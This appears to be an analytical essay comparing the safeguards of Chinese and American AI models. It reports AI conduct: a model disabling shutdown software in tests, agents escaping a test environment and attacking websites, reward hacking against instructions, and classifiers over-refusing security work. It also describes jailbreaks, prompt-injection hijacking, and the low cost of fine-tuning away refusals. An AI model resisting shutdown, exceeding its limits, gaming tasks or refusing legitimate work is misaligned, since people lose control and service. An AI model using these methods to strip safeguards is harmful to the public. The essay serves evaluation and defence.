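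An evaluator could measure that part by also testing the American model with its system-level safeguards off. In an invented example, GLM-5.2 answers 60 per cent of sensitive biology questions, while the American model answers 10 per cent with its classifiers on and 40 per cent with them off. The gap is 50 points, of which 20 come from training and 30 from the classifiers. If someone stole the American model's weights, only the 20 points from training would remain.

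Yong and colleagues (2026) independently evaluated the safety of another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. They found that its dual-use abilities (those with both harmful and legitimate uses) were similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but that it refused fewer weapons-related requests. If W and S have similar abilities and S refuses less, S is easier to misuse for a novice who would give up after a refusal. For an expert who can get past both models' refusals, the difference may be slight.

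In a similar comparison for cyber tasks, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the study again compares a model with a complete system. Its finding is also less reassuring than CAISI's, which was that GLM-5.2 was moderately robust to public jailbreaks, but the two studies tested different versions with different attacks. GLM-5.3 may be easier to jailbreak than GLM-5.2, or Anthropic's techniques may have been more effective.

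Public jailbreaks worked far more often on DeepSeek's models in 2025 than on GLM-5.2 a year later. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) found that R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. An evaluator who relied on that figure in 2026 would have expected public jailbreaks to work on GLM-5.2 almost every time.

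### Failures that hurt honest users

The failures described so far involve S helping someone who means harm. S can also fail in ways that harm honest users, who will be most of the people who switch to it if W is withheld. If S exposes them to dangers that W would not, withholding W could increase harm even if no attacker ever uses S.

Agent hijacking is the clearest case. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to sort its email, and a criminal sends the company a message with an instruction such as "forward the latest login code to this address". If the agent treats the message as an order from its user, the criminal has hijacked it without needing access to the model.

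In its 2025 evaluation, NIST found that agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow such instructions. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that in one task, DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, against 4 per cent for the American models. If honest companies moved 1,000 agents from the American models to R1, and each agent met one attack like those in the test, attempted thefts would rise from about 40 to about 370.

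GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026, when none of the attacks in CAISI's final tests hijacked it. CAISI ran agents in a simulated office and hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. For each combination of model, criminal task and hiding place, it used a preliminary round to pick the strongest of 31 public attacks, then tested that attack on new cases.

CAISI then used an automated system that kept devising new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test is better evidence of how a model would hold up against a determined criminal, because a developer can train a model to ignore attacks that are already public. But it covered only one criminal task and one hiding place, and the American models again had their system-level safeguards on.

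Censorship is a different sort of failure. TechRepublic reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government claims in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models. CAISI tested the downloaded weights, so the bias was in the model, not in a filter on DeepSeek's website. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. The American company CTGT trained another model on V4 Flash's outputs, and that model answered that the evidence showed the camps existed.

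The first of these models could seriously mislead a student or journalist, but a hacker would hardly notice its censorship, so censorship should have almost no weight in an estimate of cyber or biological misuse. Semafor also mentions officials' fear that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors for stealing data, but nobody has solid evidence that they do.

Models can also be unreliable in ways that affect honest users more than attackers. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code it had memorised, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. Help Net Security reports that Irregular considered this reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected result by breaking the rules of the task. An attacker who wants a working exploit may not care how the model found it, but a company needs an agent to obey an instruction to leave its customer database alone.

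The Beijing safety group Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of how DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash behaves as an agent and found it safer than earlier V4 models in several of them. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model still disabled software meant to shut it down in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. The figure fell to 2 per cent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere. Fangcun cautions that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

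American agents have caused more damage outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Ding and Anderson note that Anthropic also reported incidents in which its models got past security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. They report that Kimi K3 broke out of a UK AISI testing environment but did not try to breach other companies' sites. Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents using Chinese models were deceptive, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions, according to a Straits Times article on GLM-5.3. These counts can't show which country's models are less reliable, because they depend on how many people use each model, how much autonomy they give it and who publishes the failures.

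### How closed models fail

For most kinds of misuse, closed models are probably much safer for the public, as the table of protections suggests. But each added layer can fail, and some create problems that a downloaded model doesn't have.

Jailbreaks are the most familiar way safeguards fail. After Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it reports blocks their technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Because Anthropic already knew about that technique, the figure is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic expects people to find more jailbreaks and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant.

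A more serious failure would be a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour instead of one task. In its statement on the June suspension, Anthropic reports that the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding one. This is good evidence that one would be hard to find, but it isn't evidence that none exists, and criminals who found one would have an incentive to keep quiet.

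Anthropic has proposed rating each jailbreak by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily attackers could discover it. The first factor depends on the available substitutes. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the jailbreak's severity would be zero.

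The same reasoning applies to GLM-5.3. If an attacker can download a model that builds a certain kind of exploit without refusing, a jailbreak that gets Claude to build the same exploit adds little. A good substitute therefore makes W's jailbreaks less dangerous and its safeguards less valuable for that task, though the safeguards still restrict defenders who rely on Claude.

Developers discover some misuse only after it gets past their safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Refusals and classifiers had not prevented this use, but monitoring let Anthropic limit it. Nobody could have noticed the same use on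 a private copy of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

An attacker could also take over an honest customer's account. Bans deter such an attacker less, because replacing a banned account with another stolen one doesn't require passing an identity check. Stolen accounts are especially useful when different customers get different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so someone with a Mythos partner's login would get past the main restriction without a jailbreak. Refusal tests can't measure this risk, which depends on how well the partners protect their accounts and how quickly Anthropic would notice, for example, that a bank security team's account was being used to attack banks.

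Closed models also fail when they refuse people they should help. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Fortune (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, describing the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The classifier Anthropic added after Amazon's report flags harmless coding and debugging requests even more often.

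Even an accurate classifier blocks many more honest requests than malicious ones if attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 security requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of those but blocks 5 per cent of the honest ones. It stops 99 malicious requests and 4,995 honest ones, or about 50 honest requests for each malicious one. Whether this is worth it depends on what the blocked people do next. A programmer may lose only a few minutes, since Anthropic sends blocked Fable 5 requests to the older Opus 4.8. A team dealing with a break-in may not be able to wait that long, and the older model may also refuse.

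Anthropic blocks some security work intentionally. Its list of what Fable 5 should block includes penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems, because the classifier can't verify that the company has agreed to it. Anthropic plans to keep blocking this work until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. It lists log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart as harmless uses that the classifiers should allow. Yet CBS News reported that Claude Opus and Fable were among the models that obstructed Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in.

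Customers of a closed model also depend on the decisions of one company and its government. The June suspension cut off all of Fable 5's users at once. Anthropic can also change its classifiers at any time, so a security tool that relies on the model may suddenly stop working. A hospital that runs its own copy of GLM-5.2 avoids both problems but gets no automatic fixes. A hospital that uses GLM-5.2 through a host depends on that host, but can probably find another that offers the same model.

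### Why the developer's country is a poor guide

Chinese developers differ from one another in all these respects. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models and appeared harder to hijack and jailbreak. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive abilities and better defensive ones. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios. Before publishing the weights, Z.ai reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems, but the published model still attempted every attack that Irregular set.

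The differences among American models are at least as large. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the same company, are the same underlying model with very different levels of protection. With no classifier around it, gpt-oss attempted hacking tasks as readily as Kimi K3 did. For cyber misuse, whether a model is open or closed seems to predict refusals better than whether it is American or Chinese. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and most of the strongest closed ones are American.

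To find out why refusals differ, an evaluator could test four systems of similar ability: an American closed model, an American open-weight model, a Chinese model through its developer's own service, and the same Chinese model on a private server. If the Chinese model refused much more through the developer's service than on the private server, the service's safeguards would explain the difference, since the country and the weights are the same. If the two open-weight models differed when both ran privately, the evaluator could look for the cause in how each developer trained its model to refuse.

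## Test whether safeguards survive changes to the weights

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious hacking questions, but it tested the weights as Z.ai published them. The refusals may not survive if an attacker changes those weights. If W's developer is considering publishing W's weights, or fears that someone will steal them, the evaluator needs to know how hard it would be for an attacker to remove the safeguards from both W and S.

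### Why the shipped refusal rate is a poor guide

AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights, and OpenAI's testers reversed it almost completely in gpt-oss. A user can even weaken a model's refusals by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning models on harmless data made them more likely to answer harmful requests.

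For many hacking tasks, the safeguards are weak even before anyone changes the weights. AISI reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused narrow cyber tasks, and that its testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

A model's refusal rate at release is still informative for closed models, whose users can't change the weights, and for people who use an open-weight model unmodified. Other users can change an open-weight model, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make this laborious. Evaluators therefore have to measure how much work it takes to remove the safeguards.

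### Tamper-resistance as a curve

Let *c* be what an attacker spends on changing a model, including computing, training data and skilled labour. Tamper-resistance is then a curve:

H(*c*) = the greatest harmful ability an attacker can recover by spending at most *c*

H(0) is what the model offers as shipped. The curve can't fall as the budget grows, and the longer it stays low, the more tamper-resistant the model is. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines the same idea in reverse, as the number of training updates that the fastest attack in a stated set needs to reach a chosen level. Any test tries only some of the possible attacks, so the measured curve is a lower bound, and a cleverer attacker might recover more with the same budget.

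A pass-or-fail result gives only one point on this curve. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster to protect Alibaba's Qwen3-8B against a deliberately weak attack. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, with high scores for specific and convincing answers to harmful requests. After the weak attack, the undefended model scored 0.56 and the defended one 0.07. After a full-strength attack, the defended model scored at least 0.82. A developer and a critic could therefore honestly disagree about whether the defence works if each ran only one of these attacks. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues.

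Researchers often measure the effort an attack requires in training steps, which can make the attack look harder than it is. A step costs more on a large model than on a small one, and it can include few examples or many. *Open Technical Problems* notes that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An evaluator should therefore report the cost in money, and list separately the data and skills the attack required. Data will matter much more to an attacker who wants to restore filtered knowledge than to one who only wants to remove refusals.

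The attack can also damage the model. When Hossain and colleagues put no limit on the damage, the version of Qwen3-8B whose answers looked most harmful scored 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, down from 59 per cent. Such a model complies with harmful requests but may be too incompetent to help with them. Their main results therefore include only attacks that reduce the MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. Even after these attacks, a convincing answer may be wrong, so the evaluator should also give the modified model the same capability tests as the original.

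### What the main defences change

Some developers repeatedly simulate tampering with a model during training and adjust its weights so that the attacks make less progress. The best-known method, TAR, dates from 2024. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) presented TAR as an answer to safeguards that a few steps of fine-tuning could remove, and reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps while preserving harmless abilities. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) soon warned in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* against relying too much on such methods, because flawed tests can create a false sense of security.

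Hossain and colleagues then attacked a model that TAR's developers had published. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But before any attack, the defended model scored about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended one. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. When the researchers applied TAR themselves to three models, it slightly reduced harmfulness in one and had no effect on the other two. One likely weakness is that a developer can simulate only some attacks, so an attacker can choose one the developer didn't simulate.

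Circuit-breaking, also from 2024, disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful content. Its inventors proposed it mainly as protection against jailbreaks, which don't change the weights. A later version, CRL, scored 0.87 after the worst attack, almost the same as the undefended model. CRL did help against accidental damage. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the average harmfulness score was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. That could help a company adapting a model for customer service, but it hardly affects misuse. LAT, a related method that trains the model while disturbing its internal representations, also failed to stop malicious attacks. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote *TamperBench*, had helped develop LAT, so he had no obvious interest in finding that it failed.

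Unlearning tries to erase knowledge a model has already acquired. Che, Casper and colleagues tested leading methods against five kinds of attack through the prompt or other inputs and six kinds of tampering in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They could undo the unlearning within 16 steps of fine-tuning, according to the abstract published by MATS, a research training programme. Roland and colleagues found a similar weakness in MaxEnt, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about text on the forbidden subject. A little fine-tuning restored most of the lost ability, which suggests that MaxEnt had suppressed the knowledge without erasing it.

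*Open Technical Problems* reports that researchers who propose these defences often claim they resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but that the best result in tests by other people is only several hundred steps.

### Removable modules

Amodei's July post for Anthropic mentions a different approach as possibly promising for open-weight models. The approach, called GRAM, comes from Roland and colleagues in a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, and it stores knowledge of each sensitive subject in its own removable module. When the model trains on a virology paper, training always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights, so most virology-specific knowledge ends up in the module. The developer has to delete the module before publishing the weights, because anyone who downloaded the model could switch a disabled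 module back on.

Roland and colleagues claim that GRAM resists fine-tuning about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning. Their simulated attacker had only about 500,000 tokens of text on the removed subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with about 300 million. The GRAM result therefore covers only small-scale attacks, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover part of the ability.

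GRAM seemed to resist attacks better as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But the attacker had the same amount of text at every size, so the attack became smaller relative to the model's original training, which accounts for some of the improvement. The trend is also relative to unrestricted models of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, the bigger models are still better than the smaller ones at the subjects they are supposed to lack.

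None of the models had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and nobody knows whether that training would spread the knowledge back into the shared weights. The method may also suit virology better than hacking, because a dangerous ability that overlaps with a useful one, as exploit writing does with programming, may be impossible to separate cleanly. No independent test of GRAM seems to exist yet. Anthropic has not used it in any production model and says "we're not sure it ever will be".

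*Fool's Gold* (2026) proposes a defence that leaves the knowledge in the model but tries to make tampering unrewarding by deceiving attackers who remove the safeguards. The paper also tests the defence against attackers who screen the model's answers for consistency. This deception would probably work best on novices, who can't tell a false protocol from a true one.

### Who should choose the attacks

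Rosati and colleagues' study, published in October 2026, is a good example of why someone other than the defence's author should choose the attacks. It retested the models from Deep Ignorance, the filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. The researchers rewrote each model's weights in a mathematically equivalent form, which left its answers unchanged but altered how quickly it learned. They then trained the models on questions from WMDP-Bio, the test of hazardous biology knowledge, and measured their accuracy on other questions that they had held back:

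| Model | Accuracy on held-back questions after training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn quickly | 54.0% |

The filtered model's disadvantage shrank from about 15 points to 6. The slowed version of the unfiltered model did slightly worse than the ordinary filtered one, although nobody had removed any knowledge from it. A developer could therefore make an unprotected model look tamper-resistant in a test that uses one fixed attack, and an attacker could undo the slowing with little effort.

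Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper-resistance once the evaluator allows for such rewriting. Their data don't establish this, because they ran each attack only three times and the 90 per cent confidence interval for the remaining 6-point gap runs from roughly −2 to +14 points. Their attacks also lasted only 293 updates, while O'Brien and colleagues went up to 10,000 steps. The retest does show that much of filtering's measured advantage depended on the choice of attack.

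They also prove that it is possible to construct a model that contains no information about the right answers yet learns them in a single update. Proof that a developer removed some knowledge therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it.

### How to compare W and S

The evaluator should attack both models at the same range of budgets, such as $0, $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, and give both the same amount of expert time at each level. The budget should include the cost of finding a good attack. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model and reported the most harmful result. If each try cost $50, an attacker who had to repeat the whole search would spend $2,000, while one who could copy the winning configuration would spend $50.

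The test should include several kinds of modification because an attacker needs only one that works. Hossain and colleagues used nine. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper-resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations at much lower cost without changing the weights. If W's safeguards withstand $10,000 of fine-tuning but fail against a $10 manipulation of another kind, W's curve rises at $10.

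Each point on the curve needs a confidence interval that accounts for variation across harmful requests and across repeated runs of the same attack. The evaluator should use one set of requests to choose the best attack and another to score it, as when picking the best of several rival models.

The test for equivalence then applies at each budget separately. W and S might pass at nothing and at $100,000 but fail in between.

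A developer can learn from these attacks even if W stays closed. Che and colleagues found that success at tampering with a model predicts how well new attacks through its inputs will work, and that these estimates are conservative. The developer could therefore tamper with W to estimate its vulnerability to jailbreaks that nobody has discovered yet.

### Two models with the same refusal rate

Suppose two equally capable models both refuse 95 per cent of harmful requests as shipped. One loses its protection for $50 and the other for $5,000. With invented figures, the share of harmful requests that each answers is:

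| Attacker's budget | Fragile model | Durable model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5% |
| $50 | 90% | 5% |
| $500 | 90% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 90% | 90% |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 would-be attackers, 900 will spend nothing, 80 can spend $500 and 20 can spend $5,000. Each makes one request. The fragile model answers 45 people in the first group, 72 in the second and 18 in the third, or 135 in all. The durable one answers 45, 8 and 18, or 71 in all. The hundredfold difference in the cost of removing the safeguards matters only for the 80 people in the middle, such as a hobbyist with some technical skill or a small-time criminal. Someone who won't modify a model gets the same refusals from both, and a well-funded gang or an intelligence service can afford to remove the safeguards from either. The durable model loses its advantage once somebody shares a modified copy.

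The effect of withholding W depends on whether S, the substitute, is the fragile model or the durable one. If S is fragile, the people in the middle can already strip its safeguards for $50, so publishing the durable W would add almost nothing. If S is durable, withholding the fragile W's weights would keep 64 more people from getting an answer. Comparing the models' refusal rates as shipped would have shown no difference in either case.

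### Whether any deployed model has shown tamper-resistance

No published test appears to show that the refusals of any deployed American or Chinese open-weight model survive a determined attacker. *TamperBench*, the broadest evidence, tested 21 models, including versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Every model had a harmfulness score above 0.74 after at least one attack that left its general ability largely intact. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defence, each model's worst score fell between 0.86 and 0.90, so the developer's country made no visible difference.

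Smaller differences appeared within each family, but in opposite directions. After tampering, the Qwen3 models that Alibaba had trained as assistants tended to be less harmful than their base models. The Llama 3 assistants were usually more harmful than their base models, apparently because they gave better answers and not because they refused less.

These models are much smaller than the substitutes that matter most. In preliminary tests with only one or two attacks, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 to 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, so the weakness doesn't seem to disappear in larger models. But GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are both more than ten times as large as that Llama model. An attacker would need far more hardware to retrain either, which raises the cost even if the developer did nothing to protect the refusals. An evaluator should include that cost in the curve, but it will fall as computing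 gets cheaper.

Developers could produce these curves before release, but few seem to. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found nothing in public disclosures to suggest that leading open-weight developers rigorously test their models after removing the safeguards. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss, and the model's refusals did not hold. Until a developer publishes a curve that outsiders have checked, the evaluator should assume that an attacker with modest skill and a few hundred dollars can remove the refusals of a small or medium-sized open-weight model from either country. For the largest models, the evaluator should assume that the cost is higher but unknown.

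## Examine the supply of modified versions

Only the first person to remove a model's refusals has to do the work. If that person publishes the result, later attackers need only the skill to find and run it. In the invented example of 1,000 would-be attackers, the durable model answered 71 harmful requests, mainly because 900 of them would spend nothing on modifying it. Suppose somebody posts a modified copy that answers 90 per cent of requests, and half of those 900 and all of the other 100 find it. The total rises to about 518, even though the original weights are as durable as before.

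Other people may also have compressed the modified copy to fit a home computer, or put it on a server that anyone with an account can use. So an evaluator comparing W with S has to examine the modified versions in circulation as well as the originals.

### How many unrestricted versions exist

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) surveys Hugging Face for model versions whose makers deliberately removed the refusals. The researchers, from the security company 10a Labs, searched for keywords in English, Chinese and Japanese and listed everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 candidates and identified 3,471 original unrestricted models from January 2024 to early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Nobody checked its sorting against human judgement, so the totals are approximate.

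Other studies count different things. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 modified models by September 2025, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. Its search terms included "roleplay", which probably also caught some models whose makers weren't trying to remove safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from models known to be unrestricted and traced which others shared their parents or training data. This method labelled 11,598 of 17,104 models as unrestricted. The researchers tested 84 of them at random and confirmed every one, but their definition covers any model without adequate safeguards, including ordinary base models that never had refusal training. One of these base models accounts for 19 million downloads.

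Sokhansanj also tested whether the modified models do what their makers claim. He gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80 per cent on average and the unmodified ones with 19 per cent. Small models sometimes complied as often as models five times their size, but the test did not measure whether their answers would work. A small unrestricted model may comply without being capable enough to help, but an attacker can partly get around this by using two models. Sokhansanj cites a demonstration in which researchers wrote basic malware with an unrestricted model and improved it with a more capable restricted one. Withholding W wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker could pair the small model with any other capable model still available, including S.

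Removing a model's refusals has become much easier. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, describes a free tool that can automate the job in a few minutes. The head of an AI security company told NPR that the work once required a senior data scientist but can now be done on a $400 laptop. Garcia and colleagues found that the number of original unrestricted models published per month rose from about 89 before the tool appeared in late 2025 to about 338 afterwards. The tool accounted for a little over half of the later models, so the number made with other methods seems to have grown too.

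### What to count for each family

For each family of models, an evaluator should collect six figures:

| Figure | What it helps to estimate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | How many people already adapt the family | Many models don't name their parent |
| Downloads | Which versions people get | Automated systems download the same file repeatedly |
| Versions advertised as unrestricted | Whether an attacker can skip the modification | The version may still refuse, or may be incompetent |
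| Days from release to the first of these | How long the original refusals delay an unskilled attacker | The first version may not work |
| Memory needed | Who can run the model privately | Compression lowers it but may weaken the model |
| Hosts that serve it | Who can use the model without owning hardware | Hosts can change their rules or close |

The first figure is especially unreliable. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30 per cent of models on Hugging Face are listed with their parent model. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a derivative. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) leaves out compressed copies, while Garcia and colleagues count them because those are the versions most people can run.

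No published study appears to have measured the time from release to the first unrestricted version for the model families compared here, although anyone could calculate it from upload dates. Sokhansanj found that bursts of modified models tended to follow major open releases, which suggests that people are ready to modify new models. The evaluator should record the date of the first version that both answers harmful requests and keeps most of the original model's ability.

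### How the main families compare

The available figures are patchy, and they predate GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In this table, the downloads and derivative shares come from Lambert and Brand, and the last column is a rough calculation from the percentages that Garcia and colleagues report:

| Family | Downloads of a leading version, to May 2026 | Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | Share of unrestricted versions and copies, 2024 to March 2026 |
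|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 207 million (2 billion parameters) | 69% | About 30% |
| Llama | 152 million (8 billion) | 11% | About 30% |
| gpt-oss | 68 million (20 billion) | No figure | Part of the 9% from smaller Western families |
| DeepSeek | 25 million (671 billion) | No figure | Part of the 8% from Chinese families other than Qwen |
| Kimi | 12 million (over 250 billion) | No figure | Part of the same 8% |
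| GLM | 8 million (over 250 billion) | No figure | Part of the same 8% |

Qwen and Llama lead largely because they come in small sizes. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. The most common size among Sokhansanj's modified models was 8.1 billion parameters, and the most common file size was 15.8 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. DeepSeek concentrates on large models and accounts for 47 per cent of downloads of models with at least 250 billion parameters.

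Lambert and Brand compare models of different sizes by dividing each model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. This gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 20 after 180 days. After 90 days, Kimi K2.5 scored about 10 and GLM-5 about 7, while DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1. By this measure, the American gpt-oss is unusually popular for its size, although it has far fewer raw downloads than the small Qwen models.

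Licences for the Qwen and DeepSeek families have become less of an obstacle to modification. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba allowed only research use of two sizes of Qwen 2.5, and that DeepSeek limited redistribution of V3. Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 have licences that permit broad use, modification and redistribution. A stricter licence mostly affects companies worried about lawsuits. Lin and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the unrestricted open models behind the web applications they studied were used in breach of their licences.

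Easy installation seems to matter more than the number of versions. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend unrestricted models. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025. The growth began before the automated tool appeared, at about the time a popular registry let users install such models with one command. One family of unrestricted models, available in that registry by default, powers 30 per cent of the applications. A count of uploads alone would not show how widely that family is used.

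### Why Kimi K3 spreads differently

Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. That is about 90 times the most common file size among the modified models Sokhansanj studied. Few people can store and run a model this large, let alone modify it and check that it still works.

The hardware is easier to rent than to buy. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips, but the rental company Vast.ai claims in *Kimi K3* that one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips can run the model. Vast.ai has a financial interest in that claim, but both figures could be right if Moonshot's is for serving many users efficiently. A criminal group with a single user might need only the eight-chip server.

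Most people will reach Kimi K3 through a host, so the evaluator should count hosts and examine their rules. One modified copy on a server could supply thousands of attackers but count as a single download. Such hosting seems to have been uncommon in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one unrestricted model among the 529 on OpenRouter. Garcia and colleagues have since described a company that sells access to several unrestricted models, including a modified version of a small GLM model.

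Moonshot's licence gives it some influence over large hosts. Companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Moonshot could use these agreements to require monitoring. Small hosts don't need an agreement, and criminal hosts would ignore the requirement to get one.

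A large model's abilities can also spread through smaller models trained on its outputs. DeepSeek R1 had 24.8 million downloads by May 2026, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers had 24.7 million. If someone trained a smaller model on Kimi K3's outputs, people who can't run K3 might get part of its ability on ordinary hardware. The evaluator should list such a model under both families, because its knowledge and refusals may come from different developers.

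Moonshot says it cut hacking data before publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro in October (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). An unrestricted version of the older K3 may therefore be the one to look for when assessing hacking risk.

### Safeguards lost by accident

Hossain and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals. Suppose a hospital trains a model on thousands of staff questions, each with a helpful answer. None of the data is harmful, but it contains no refusals, so training on it can make the model more likely to answer dangerous questions too.

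One of Sokhansanj's unmodified models, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, may be an example. It complied with 39 per cent of the unsafe requests, while none of the other four unmodified models exceeded 18 per cent. The test can't show whether DeepSeek's training made Qwen less likely to refuse or DeepSeek started from a version that rarely refused.

Derivatives are too popular for an evaluator to ignore. On Hugging Face, 21 per cent of downloads are of fine-tuned models and another 16 per cent are of models with further pretraining, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). An evaluator could take the 20 most downloaded derivatives of W and of S, repeat the refusal tests on each, and report what share of downloads goes to versions that fail. A medical or legal model with weak refusals could suit an attacker well. It wouldn't appear in a search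 for unrestricted models, and a platform would have no obvious reason to remove it.

### What platforms and hosts can still block

Hugging Face can remove a model, but when Lin and colleagues studied the platform, it acted only after users reported a model. A third of the unrestricted models the researchers found had already spread to at least one of five other platforms. Removing the other two-thirds from Hugging Face might have made them much harder for newcomers to find, but it could not have affected private copies.

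Garcia and colleagues argue that removing originals achieves little, because people have made an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each. But this average is misleading, because one producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the copies, or more than nine each, while the other originals average fewer than two. Some originals may have no copies, and removing those would work. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the copies, so action against them would affect more of the supply than action against three producers, at least until other people took over the copying.

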